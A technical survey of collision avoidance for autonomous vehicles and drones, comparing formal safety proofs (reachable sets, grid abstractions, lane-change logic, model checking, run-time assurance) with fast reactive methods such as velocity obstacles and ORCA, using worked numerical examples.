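# Collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles and drones: formal guarantees versus real-time control

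## What a collision-avoidance proof covers and what it costs to compute

Collision avoidance is the part of a vehicle's control that keeps it from hitting other vehicles, people and fixed objects. In a self-driving car or a drone, software reads measurements of the surroundings and sends steering, braking or thrust commands many times a second. Researchers from program verification and control theory look for a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that no collision occurs in any behaviour that a stated model of the vehicles and their surroundings allows. Roboticists have more often prioritised producing a sensible command quickly. They use reactive controllers, which choose each command from the current situation with little planning ahead, and support them with simulations and test runs.

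Designers want both formal guarantees and real-time control but mostly cannot get them together, largely because a proof takes too much computation. A controller has between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds to compute each command, while a proof has to cover every situation in the model, including many that this particular vehicle will never meet. Clement, Perrin-Gilbert and Schlehuber-Caissier (2023), in *Layered controller synthesis for dynamic multi-agent systems*, write that the high complexity of formal methods typically keeps them out of controllers that must run in real time. A program runs in real time if every answer arrives before a fixed deadline, such as the next control step; a good average speed is not enough. Computation that cannot finish by the deadline has to be done offline, before the vehicle sets off, and only the rest can be done on board while it moves.

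### States, and which of them are safe

The state is the list of numbers that describe the vehicles at one moment, such as their positions, speeds and headings. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft that fly in formation at the same height and must never come within 30 metres of each other. Their state has eight numbers, two for position and two for velocity per aircraft. The four position numbers are enough to check whether the rule holds now, but not whether it will continue to hold, because the second aircraft may be just over 30 metres away and closing too fast to turn away in time. The paper therefore defines a state as safe only if the controller, within the limits of the engines and brakes, keeps the aircraft at least 30 metres apart from that moment on. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations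 for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots among obstacles, since a robot can still have room in front of it when it is already too late to avoid a collision.

The simplest case has one car and one stopped obstacle straight ahead. The state consists of the speed *v* of the controlled car, called the ego vehicle in the literature, and its distance *d* to the obstacle. If the car brakes at a constant rate *b*, it needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so the state is safe exactly when *d* is at least that large. For example, a car 39 m away at 19 m/s that brakes at once at 5 m/s² stops in 361/10 = 36.1 m, with 2.9 m to spare. At 20 m/s from the same distance, it would need 40 m and would hit the obstacle.

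### Reachable sets and overapproximation

A formal guarantee has to cover every state and everything that can happen next. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguish verification, in which an engineer checks a finished controller against a requirement, from synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a controller that meets the requirement. Both concern the closed loop, meaning the controller and the vehicle analysed together over time. Where wind, other drivers or imperfect actuators affect the outcome, the model allows several next states after the same command, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them. A weaker kind of result shows only that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.

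Collision-avoidance proofs usually use the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into within a given time. If none of those states is a collision, no collision can occur in that time. The exact reachable set is rarely available, so researchers compute an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains the exact one. If the overapproximation contains no collision states, the system cannot reach one in that time.

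This reasoning works in one direction only, because a collision state inside the larger set may or may not belong to the true reachable set. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) notes that the distance between the two sets usually remains unknown. A reported collision may therefore be a spurious counterexample, one that the vehicle cannot produce. Proving that a collision can happen requires a set that lies wholly inside the true one. Engineers call a method conservative when it rejects some actions that are safe. Every overapproximation is conservative to some degree, and most of the practical argument about formal methods is over how conservative they are.

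### The braking car on a grid

A car has infinitely many possible distances and speeds, but a computer can check only finitely many cases, so discretisation groups the possibilities into a finite number of cells. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a proof about the cells also holds for the vehicle. Every state must fall into exactly one cell, so in the guide each cell includes its lower edge and leaves its upper edge to the neighbouring cell. The finite model must also contain a transition from cell A to cell B whenever some state in A can move to a state in B in one time step. Every real trajectory then has a matching path through the cells, so a proof that no path reaches a collision also proves that no trajectory does.

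For the braking car, the check only has to test the worst corner of each cell, where the distance is shortest and the speed highest. Suppose the cells measure 5 m by 2 m/s. A car at 39 m and 19 m/s falls into the cell from 35 to 40 m and 18 to 20 m/s, whose worst corner is 35 m at 20 m/s. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m, so the check rejects the cell, even though the car itself would stop in time. With cells of 1 m by 0.5 m/s, the same car falls into the cell from 39 to 40 m and 19 to 19.5 m/s. Stopping from the worst corner now takes 38.0 m and 39 m is available, so the check accepts the cell.

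Splitting cells only where a proof has failed takes less computation than making every cell smaller. After a failure, the checking program returns a path that ends in a collision, and a second computation replays this path with the real equations of motion. If at some step no real state can follow the path, the path is spurious, and the program splits the cell at that step and tries the proof again.

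Peper and colleagues measured this loss in an experiment with a car-like vehicle that has a position, a heading and a constant speed, and that had to reach a goal without coming too near an obstacle. They used 60 cells along each of the three axes, or 216,000 cells. When they enclosed each cell's next states in a box, they verified about 22% of the cells from which the vehicle truly succeeds. Tighter shapes took nearly eighteen times as long to build and still gave 22%. Some of the shortfall comes from requiring the vehicle to reach a goal, and has little to do with collisions. If the enclosure of a cell's next states overlaps the cell itself, the finite model allows the vehicle to stay there forever. After Peper and colleagues proved that the vehicle always leaves such cells and deleted the loops, the share verified with the tighter shapes rose from 19.5% to 40.1%. Splitting cells after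 failed proofs did not help on this vehicle. Starting from 8,000 cells, it nearly doubled their number, but the share verified stayed at 9% with the tighter shapes and fell with boxes.

### Why more vehicles mean so many more cells

For distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, the coarse grid for the braking car has 20 × 15 = 300 cells and the fine one has 100 × 60 = 6,000. A computer can handle either easily. If a proof has to consider three such cars together, each cell of one car can occur with each cell of the others, which makes 300³ or 27 million combinations on the coarse grid and 6,000³ or 216 billion on the fine one. Moving to the fine grid multiplies the number of cases by 20 for one car and by 8,000 for three. A program that spent a microsecond on each combination would finish the coarse grid in 27 seconds and the fine one in two and a half days.

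A grid with *M* points per state variable and *n* variables has *Mⁿ* points, and the complexity analysis in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) shows that computing time grows in proportion to that number. Each additional vehicle adds its own variables to the exponent. *ConDR* (2026), a paper on learned approximations to reachability problems, includes a test with three cooperating cars. The cars together have nine state variables, too many to compute an exact reference solution, so the approximation can't be checked against one.

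The same computational limit applies to a single vehicle with a detailed model. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a yearly comparison of verification tools, covers an automated vehicle with seven state variables. The grid had only five to seven cells per variable, or 157,500 in total. Building the finite model took 18,799 seconds (just over five hours), and constructing the controller took another 89,761 seconds (about a day). The certified probability that the vehicle reaches its target was zero because no cell lay entirely inside the target region. The bound is correct but useless, as can happen when limited computation forces a coarse grid.

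Set propagation, an alternative to grid methods, starts from one set of states and pushes it forward through the equations of motion. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), many methods of this kind scale polynomially with the number of state variables, while grid methods scale exponentially. However, the result covers only the starting set, while a grid covers every state at once.

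### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

A proof that the controller's commands are safe usually assumes that they arrive on time. To justify this assumption, the designer must show that the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take, fits the deadline. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that testing generally underestimates this time because it covers only some of the possible inputs and processor states. A guarantee needs an upper bound from analysis of the program and the processor. The bound must never be too low, but if it is much too high, the designer pays for computing power that sits idle. Modern processors complicate the analysis. Wilhelm and colleagues describe one on which a memory access that finds its data in the cache can lead to a longer total run, because the processor then mispredicts what to do next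 and has to undo the work.

These methods are hard to apply to driving software. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which localisation has a deadline of 20 ms, perception runs every 100 ms and control runs every 30 ms. Execution times vary with the number of objects in view, the density of the laser measurements and what else is running on the same chips, so a single fixed bound is far too pessimistic, and a measured maximum plus a margin may still be too low. Yano and Azumi conclude that designers cannot rule out occasional missed deadlines and need a fallback, such as an emergency stop, that is guaranteed to run when a deadline is missed. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) adds that bounds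 are even harder to derive when messages between components can arrive late.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that the car stops in 36.1 m is correct, but a small change in its assumptions is enough to make it irrelevant. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| The proof assumes that | The car hits the obstacle if |
|---|---|
| it brakes at 5 m/s² | it manages less than about 4.6 m/s², for instance on a wet road |
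| the obstacle stays where it is | the obstacle rolls towards the car at 1 m/s |
| the distance is 39 m | the sensor reads 3 m too much |
| it brakes at once | braking begins more than 0.15 seconds late |

The last row shows the effect of timing. In the Autoware configuration, one perception period and one control period add up to 130 ms, in which the car covers about 2.5 of its 2.9 spare metres, and planning takes further time. When vehicles coordinate, a proof that relies on another vehicle's announced plan also assumes that the message arrives and that the other vehicle follows the plan.

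Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that the guarantee no longer holds when the deviation is significant. The standard repair is to model the deviation as a bounded disturbance and prove safety for every value within the bounds. This works, but somebody has to choose the bounds, and wider bounds make the method more conservative. If the model of the braking car permits any braking rate down to 4.5 m/s², the required distance rises to 40.1 m, and the proof no longer covers a car that would have stopped comfortably on a dry road.

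### Ways to divide the work

The most direct approach is to prove everything offline. In earlier work on traffic, as Clement and colleagues describe it, researchers discretise and overapproximate, then prove that no collision occurs for a fixed set of controllers and manoeuvres. The vehicle then carries out only what they have already proved. The lane-change example below takes this approach, and it also requires simplifying the road. A planner can be correct by construction but too slow to use, as with the nine cars at an intersection that Clement and colleagues studied. They trained a neural network on the planner's solutions, and the network runs in real time but has no formal guarantee. Research on velocity obstacles, a geometric method that picks a new velocity in milliseconds, starts with a fast method and examines what can be proved about it.

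Another option is to do the heavy computation once, in advance, and store the results in a table for lookup on board. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a grid method, assigns each state a value whose sign shows whether a collision can still be avoided. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the computing time and storage such a table needs for a small race car. With three state variables, the computation took over 38 hours on a powerful workstation and filled 719 MB. With six, they had to use a coarser grid, and the computation still took over 115 hours and filled 2.4 GB. In simulation, the car using the six-variable table crashed before finishing three laps because the values interpolated between the coarse grid points were too imprecise. Each table is also computed for fixed surroundings, so a new obstacle requires a new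 table. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers compressed a stored table into neural networks.

Gould and colleagues moved the check into the control loop. At each step, their program draws 1,024 candidate command sequences and computes boxes for each that are certain to contain the car for the next 0.6 seconds, provided disturbances stay within the stated bounds. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces, so the program only has to compute how fast each face could move outwards in the worst case. This takes about twice as much computation as simulating a single trajectory. The program discards every candidate whose boxes touch the edge of the track and applies the best of the rest. The loop ran at nearly 60 cycles a second on a graphics processor. In 540 simulated runs, the car crashed 26 times, compared with 141 for the same planner without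 the boxes. Of the 26 crashes, 25 began so close to the edge that the program never found a safe command.

Gould and colleagues list several limits of the proof behind these figures. The proof covers only 0.6 seconds, so the car may steer into a state from which no safe command exists. The program can fail to find a safe sequence that does exist. It also approximates the test against the edge of the track by following only the corners of each box, which they call "a strong indication" that the exact test would pass. The theorem therefore covers a slightly different program from the one that ran. The model car drove more than 35 laps without a collision, while cameras around the room tracked its position and a desktop computer steered it by radio. The speed of nearly 60 cycles a second was measured on that computer and is not a worst-case bound.

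In two of the road-traffic cases below, the vehicle also does the safety check on board. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety reduces the proof to a formula for a safe following distance, which a car can evaluate with very little computation. In the other case, the vehicle computes reachable sets of the surrounding road users for each planned trajectory.

### Run-time assurance

The remaining arrangement leaves the fast controller unproved and puts a small, checked mechanism between it and the vehicle. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues break it down into a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot; a backup controller with a simple safe manoeuvre; a monitor that watches the state for approaching danger; and a switch that selects which controller's command goes to the vehicle. The proof concerns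 only the backup, the monitor and the switch, so it does not get harder when the primary controller becomes more complicated, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller's software is updated.

For the braking car, the backup is full braking. Before each control step, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop after the worst command the primary controller could give, say an acceleration of 3 m/s². With a control step of 0.1 seconds, the car at 39 m and 19 m/s would end the step 37.1 m away at 19.3 m/s and would need 37.2 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes now. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the car would end up 38.0 m away and need 36.7 m, so the primary controller can stay in control for one more step. A shorter control step therefore makes the monitor less conservative without changing the brakes or the proof.

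The monitor can compare the state with a safe set computed offline. This check takes almost no time on board, but computing the set becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre on board and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane that cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe a sliding scale between the two methods. A larger safe end region computed offline shortens the manoeuvre that the vehicle has to simulate, and a shorter simulation is also less sensitive to noise.

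The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has saved pilots' lives. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system, which the US Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They were concerned that an overly conservative system would intervene unnecessarily, and one pilot told the researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. So the designers asked test pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system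 to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

Three of the later cases belong to this family. In one, researchers verified a learned controller for model race cars offline, then monitored on board whether the assumptions of the proof still held. The quadrotor teams use a safety filter, which changes the desired command as little as possible, whereas a simplex system replaces it. The eight outdoor drones had to do their run-time checks over a slow radio, so their guarantee depended heavily on the assumption about communication.

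## Lane changes proved safe on a simplified road

A grid over positions and speeds grows with every car added, so it cannot cover a motorway with an unlimited number of cars. In *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, Hilscher, Linker and colleagues (2011) proved without a grid that no two cars ever reserve the same stretch of lane. Their proof compares only two cars at a time, however many are on the road. It leaves out the physics of braking and steering, which must be supplied separately.

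### The abstract road

The road in the model is infinitely long, has lanes numbered from 0 to *N* and carries traffic in one direction. A snapshot of the traffic lists each car's position, speed and acceleration, the lanes it has reserved and the lane it claims, if any. A reservation starts at the car's rear and reaches as far ahead as the car needs to stop. For example, a 4.5 m car driving at 30 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² reserves 94.5 m. A claim has the same length but lies on a neighbouring lane, and it works like a turn signal. Traffic is safe when no two reservations overlap, even if claims overlap with reservations or each other.

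The snapshot can change in six ways. Time passes and the cars move, or a car changes its acceleration, claims a neighbouring lane, withdraws the claim, turns the claim into a reservation, or gives up one of its two reserved lanes. During a lane change, a car reserves both lanes.

Each car has a limited view of the road, long enough for the fastest car with the weakest brakes to stop within it. Multi-Lane Spatial Logic is a formal language for statements about such a view. The formula re(A) ⌢ free ⌢ re(B) holds on a stretch of one lane that divides into A's reservation, then free space, then B's reservation. A second operator stacks lanes, and angle brackets mean "somewhere in the view". The safety requirement is that the reservations of any two different cars *c* and *d* never overlap: ¬⟨re(*c*) ∧ re(*d*)⟩. This formula contains no lengths in metres. Hilscher and colleagues had originally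 included a way to measure length but found, to their surprise, that neither the controllers nor the proofs needed it.

### One lane change, step by step

Every car runs a distance controller and a lane-change controller. The distance controller keeps reservations apart within a lane. It accelerates the car only if there is room ahead and brakes when the car in front slows down. The lane-change controller is a timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks.

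Suppose car E drives in lane 1 at 25 m/s with its rear at 200 m, so it reserves the road from 200 to 267 m. Car C drives in lane 2 at 30 m/s with its rear at 100 m, so it reserves the road from 100 to 194.5 m.

1. E claims the stretch from 200 to 267 m on lane 2.
2. E checks whether the claim overlaps any other car's reservation or claim. If C were 10 m further ahead, its reservation would reach 204.5 m and E would withdraw. Here there is no overlap, so E enters a waiting state, where it may stay for a limited time and only while the claim remains clear. C's reservation gains 5 m on the claim every second and would reach it after 1.1 seconds.
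3. Before then, E turns the claim into a reservation and starts to move over. The model has no steering in it and simply assumes that the manoeuvre finishes within a fixed time. E is now the car ahead of C, so C's distance controller has to slow C down before the remaining gap closes.
4. When the time is up, E gives up lane 1.

If a car in lane 3 claims the same part of lane 2, at least one of the two cars withdraws its claim before either can reserve the space. Hilscher and colleagues point out that an earlier safety analysis, from the California PATH project on automated highways, did not cover two cars heading for the same lane.

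### Why two reservations never overlap

The proof assumes that no reservations overlap at the start, that every car has a distance controller that prevents overlaps while cars drive and change speed, and that every car runs the lane-change controller. It then uses induction on the number of changes since the start.

Suppose that no reservations overlap after *k* changes. If time then passes or a car accelerates, the distance controllers keep the reservations apart by assumption. Making a claim, withdrawing a claim or giving up a lane creates no reservation. The remaining case is a car turning its claim into a reservation. The controller allows this only from the waiting state, in which the claim overlaps no other car's reservation. The car's existing reservation doesn't overlap another car's either, because no reservations overlapped after *k* changes. Since the new reservation covers exactly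 the space of the old claim, there is still no overlap after change *k* + 1.

Most of the physical difficulty is in meeting the second assumption, that cars can keep their distance. The induction shows that changing lanes adds no danger when they already do.

It also assumes that E knows C's braking distance. Hilscher and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which a car knows its own braking distance but only the physical size of the others. E broadcasts a request for a helper, which must be a car behind E on the target lane that is not changing lanes itself. Because C knows its own braking distance, it can check whether its reservation is clear of E's claim. After answering yes, C refuses every other car that asks to move in between. If no answer comes in time, E may change lanes only if it sees no car behind it on the target lane. A lost message can therefore prevent the lane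 change but does not cause a collision, under a fourth assumption that E can see at least as far back as the longest reservation any car could need.

### Supplying the missing physics

Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, fill in much of what the abstract model omits. They compute the braking distance from the equations of motion, treating the car ahead as if it stopped dead, and get the familiar *v*²/(2*b*). They then replace each formula in the controllers with a comparison of sensor readings that implies it. For keeping distance, the measured gap to the car ahead must exceed the car's own safety distance. For a lane change, three conditions must hold:

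- the gap to the next car ahead on the target lane exceeds the car's own safety distance
- the gap to the next car behind on that lane exceeds the longest braking distance of any car
- no car on the far side of the target lane is signalling to move into it

Any lane change that passes these tests would also pass the abstract check, so the safety proof still applies. The second condition makes the controller conservative. If the fastest car on the road drives at 40 m/s, the gap behind must exceed 160 m. The gap between E and C is only 95.5 m, so E stays in its lane, although the abstract controller would have allowed the lane change.

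This version works without radio because Olderog and colleagues wanted an equipped car to be able to drive among ordinary ones. The theorem still requires the other drivers to keep their distance and follow the same protocol. The distance controller that they prove safe switches between full throttle and full braking. They also describe a smoother variant but do not prove it safe separately. To change lanes, the car steers through a fixed sequence of wheel angles, and they note that a further controller has to correct any deviation from the new lane.

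### Country roads, intersections and machine-checked proofs

An overtaking car on a country road enters the lane of oncoming traffic, so lengths matter. *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* (Hilscher, Linker and Olderog, 2013) added length measurement to the logic and divided overtaking into pulling out, passing and returning. Before pulling out, the car checks that its claim is clear and that there is room to return in front of the slower car. The oncoming lane must also be free for the length of the whole manoeuvre plus the distance an oncoming car could cover during it. The slower car must hold its speed and let no other car into the gap ahead of it.

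They estimate that a car at 100 km/h passing one at 80 km/h takes 17 seconds and about 500 m of road, and requires a view of 1.5 km. The car must know the reservation of every vehicle in that view, which they concede would need very powerful sensors.

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Autonomous Urban Traffic* (Hilscher and Schwammberger, 2016) extended the approach to intersections, where a car also claims and reserves the crossing segments on its path. It assumed perfect knowledge. *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (2017) dropped that assumption by letting other cars at the intersection act as helpers, and it sketched the same kind of induction. None of this work had included traffic rules, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), which set out to add them.

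Hilscher and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Their 2013 paper corrects a technical mistake in the definitions of the 2011 one and notes that the earlier results still hold. In *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), Linker rebuilt the motorway argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically. Linker first proved safety for cars with strong sensors, then weakened the sensors and had to amend the constraints on the controllers to keep the guarantee. The logic in general has no fully automatic proof method. *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) shows that an extended version is undecidable, so no program can settle every formula. However, *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (2017) proves that a program can always check one given sequence of snapshots.

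### Searching every case with a model checker

A model checker is a program that searches every state a finite model can reach and returns a path to a violation if one exists. It can therefore test an existing collision-avoidance program, even one that wasn't designed with a proof in mind. In *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues built such a test at Mälardalen University in Sweden. They first reduced the vehicle's continuous motion to a finite model in two steps.

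The first step replaces the vehicle's real path with its reference path, a chain of straight lines between waypoints. The real vehicle strays from these lines, but if its tracking error has a Lyapunov function (a mathematical certificate that the error stays bounded), it never strays further than some distance *L*. A reference path that stays more than *L* away from every obstacle is then safe for the real vehicle too. The method is conservative because it rejects some reference paths that the vehicle could follow safely.

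The second step replaces continuous time with samples, taken often enough that no obstacle travels further than *L* between them. For moving obstacles, *L* also includes the obstacle's own tracking error. With *L* at 0.5 m and obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s, the model needs a sample at least every 0.25 seconds.

The proof of this second step has a small gap. Gu and colleagues argue that if an obstacle is more than *L* away at two successive samples but closer in between, it must have crossed the vehicle's path and so travelled further than *L*. But an obstacle can pass just beyond the end of the path segment without crossing it, and come as close as about 0.87 *L* between samples. Checking against a margin about 12% larger would close the gap.

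The model checker, UPPAAL STRATEGO, calls the collision-avoidance program as a black box. It checks whether any path leads to a collision and whether every path eventually reaches the destination. An obstacle may appear with any heading, but the model leaves out starting positions so close that no vehicle could avoid a collision. Obstacles may change direction only once every several samples.

The program under test steers by dipole flow fields, which push the vehicle and a moving obstacle apart like magnets. The program failed in every scenario. In one counterexample, the fields pulled the vehicle towards the obstacle. In another, an obstacle came head-on, and the vehicle reversed, turned back and reversed again until it reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it. Gu and colleagues flipped the direction of the force in the first case and added a slight turn in the second, then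 reran the check on a server with 48 processors and 256 GB of memory.

| Obstacles | Trip length (time units) | States searched for a collision | Time | Collision found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, one speed | 25 | 547,617 | 2.7 s | no |
| one, one speed | 85 | 3,222,290 | 15.3 s | no |
| one, three speeds | 15 | 12,317,809 | 1.0 min | no |
| two, one speed | 15 | 1,398,011 | 7.6 s | yes |

The last search was short because it could stop at the first collision. To show that the vehicle still always reaches its destination with two obstacles, the model checker searched 226.9 million states in 43 minutes, over 400 times as many states as with one obstacle on a longer trip. Splitting the 85-unit trip into three parts halved the largest search but left the total time at 15.3 seconds. The repaired program is proved safe against one obstacle for the parameters that Gu and colleagues entered,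 and is known to fail against two.

### Model checking on board

None of these searches would fit into a control step, but model checking can run in real time if the model is small enough. Chandler, Porr and colleagues ran it on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 3 in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), which extends a 2023 workshop paper. An earlier project had connected the standard model checker SPIN to a driving simulator. Verification took about 20 ms, but compiling the model and exchanging messages took about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a minimal model checker directly into the robot's code.

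The robot has a LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns the surroundings as a set of points about five times a second. The program checks only whether a few rectangles around the robot contain any points, rather than dividing the area into a fine grid, and uses the results to label a model with 15 states. The robot can drive straight or turn 90 degrees left or right.

When a point appears in the rectangle ahead, the program shifts all the points to where they would be once the robot has driven up to the obstacle. It then checks the strips to the left and right. If one is empty, the robot plans to turn that way and drive on. If both are blocked at close range, it turns twice and goes back the way it came. Otherwise the program searches for a longer plan, in which the robot turns, drives part of the way, turns again and continues. Chandler and colleagues give the model checker the claim that no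 safe path to open space exists, and use the counterexample as the plan.

Across 92 plans in an enclosed test area, each decision took between 2.5 and 21.62 ms, against a deadline of 100 ms. The average was 6.6 ms for the shortest plans and 11.49 ms for the longest. The search needed at most 372 bytes of memory. These are measured times, not a worst-case bound, but a bound should be easier to derive here than for a full driving system because the numbers of laser points and states are fixed.

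Chandler and colleagues compared the robot's model-checking controller with a simpler one that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each controller made 45 runs starting inside a cul-de-sac, and the simpler one collided three times while the model-checking one never did. Each also made two five-minute runs in the enclosed area. The simpler controller collided ten times in total and got stuck in the cul-de-sac, while the model-checking one had no collisions. On a second robot, one of nine runs went wrong when the program avoided an obstacle that did not exist, apparently because of faulty laser readings.

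An appendix gives informal proofs of two properties. First, the robot can't get trapped in a corner by alternating left and right turns, because no plan in the model contains a left turn directly followed by a right turn, or the reverse. Second, no obstacle enters a safe zone around the robot while it drives straight, provided the rectangle it watches is as wide as the zone and reaches far enough ahead to cover one control step. Both proofs assume that nothing in the surroundings moves and that sensor and steering errors stay within limits.

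The robot in the tests did not meet the condition on width, because Chandler and colleagues made the rectangle narrower than the safe zone so that the robot could get through tight passages. They acknowledge that the robot's tail could therefore have hit something during a turn. The second proof thus does not cover the robot that completed the collision-free runs.

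## Velocity obstacles: choosing a new velocity in milliseconds

Chandler and colleagues' robot can plan within milliseconds because it has few manoeuvres to choose from and treats everything around it as standing still. Velocity obstacles are about as fast among many moving neighbours. The method assumes that everyone will keep their present speed and direction for the next few seconds. All paths over that time are then straight lines, so checking them for collisions takes only plane geometry.

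### The cone of forbidden velocities

Fiorini and Shiller introduced velocity obstacles in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (1998), using a robot A and an obstacle B that are both discs. They shrink A to a point and enlarge B by A's radius, so the two collide when the point enters the enlarged disc. This will happen if a line drawn from A in the direction of the relative velocity, A's velocity minus B's, hits the enlarged disc. The directions that hit it form a cone with its tip at A and its sides touching the disc. Shifting this cone by B's velocity gives the velocity obstacle, the set of A's velocities that lead to a collision. A avoids B with any velocity outside this set, for as long as B keeps its velocity.

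With several obstacles, the robot's velocity has to lie outside every cone. Fiorini and Shiller work out which velocities the robot's motors can reach by the next step and discard those that lie inside a cone. The remaining velocities can fall into separate regions, for example one for passing in front of the obstacle and one for passing behind it. In their main example, an automated car crosses a motorway from the fast lane to an exit ramp. The program recomputes the cones at regular intervals because other vehicles change speed.

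### When both sides get out of the way

This account assumes that the obstacle never reacts. If the obstacle is another robot running the same program, the two start to oscillate, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008). Suppose two robots are on a collision course and each swerves far enough to avoid the collision alone. At the next step, each detects that the other has swerved, so its own old velocity is now free of collisions. Each returns to that velocity because it leads straight to the goal, which puts them back on a collision course.

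Their remedy is for each robot to make half the correction, choosing the average of its current velocity and some velocity outside the cone. This moves the tip of the cone to the average of the two robots' velocities. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha prove that two robots that both choose velocities outside these shifted cones will not collide, provided that they pass each other on the same side. They will pass on the same side if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because whenever A's smallest correction is **u**, B's is −**u**. The old velocities remain inside the shifted cones, so neither robot returns to its old velocity.

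The program they tested departs from these proofs in two ways. It looks for velocities close to the robot's preferred velocity, which leads to its goal and need not be close to its current one. It can also choose a velocity inside a cone, because in a crowd the cones can cover every velocity the robot can reach. The program tries 250 reachable velocities and picks the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty increases with the distance from the preferred velocity and is higher the sooner a collision is expected.

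In simulation this worked well. Twelve agents (the usual term for robots, drones or simulated pedestrians) started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. They followed smooth paths without collisions, whereas the original cones produced chaotic paths. With 1,000 agents, a 1.66 GHz dual-core processor computed more than ten steps a second, or less than 0.1 ms per agent per step. Each agent considered only neighbours within eight times its own radius.

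### ORCA: one half-plane per neighbour

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, replaces the trial velocities with an exact calculation. Van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha described it in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). They consider only collisions within a time window *τ*, which cuts the tip off the cone and so permits slow approaches. The forbidden relative velocities are

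VO = { **v** : ‖**p**_A + **v***t* − **p**_B‖ < *r*_A + *r*_B for some *t* from 0 to *τ* },

where **p** stands for the positions and *r* for the radii. If the current relative velocity lies in this set, let **u** be the smallest change that moves it to the edge, and **n** the outward direction there. Agent A may then choose any velocity **v** with

(**v** − (**v**_A + ½**u**)) · **n** ≥ 0.

These velocities lie on one side of a straight line, so they form a half-plane. B gets the mirror image, with −**u** and −**n**.

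A's velocity changes by at least half the length of **u** in the direction **n**, and B's changes by at least as much in the opposite direction, so their relative velocity moves at least the length of **u** in the direction **n**. Because the forbidden set is convex, all of it lies on the near side of the tangent line at the point where **u** reaches its edge. The new relative velocity lies on that line or beyond it.

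An agent with ten neighbours has ten half-planes. It chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one among those that lie in all ten half-planes and within its speed limit. This is a small linear programme, an optimisation with straight-line constraints, with only two unknowns in the plane or three in the air. The 2011 paper reports simulations in which computing velocities for all of several thousand robots took only a few milliseconds.

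### Two drones head-on

Suppose two drones, each with a radius of 0.5 m, fly straight at each other at 2 m/s each, with their centres 10 m apart. Their relative speed is 4 m/s. The enlarged disc has a radius of 1 m, so the sine of the angle between the centre line and the side of the cone is 1/10. The smallest change in relative velocity that leaves the cone is therefore 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 m/s, and each drone changes its velocity by 0.2 m/s, almost entirely sideways. When they pass 2.5 seconds later, each has moved half a metre to the side and they just touch, so in practice designers enter a larger radius than the real one. In an exactly head-on approach, left and right are equally good, so the drones also need a common rule, such as always passing on the right.

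The shorter the distance, the larger the change. The table assumes that each drone can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction.

| Distance between centres | Change per drone | Time needed for the change | Time to contact on the old course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 s | 2.25 s |
| 5 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.20 s | 1.00 s |
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s | 0.33 s | 0.50 s |
| 1.5 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 s | 0.125 s |

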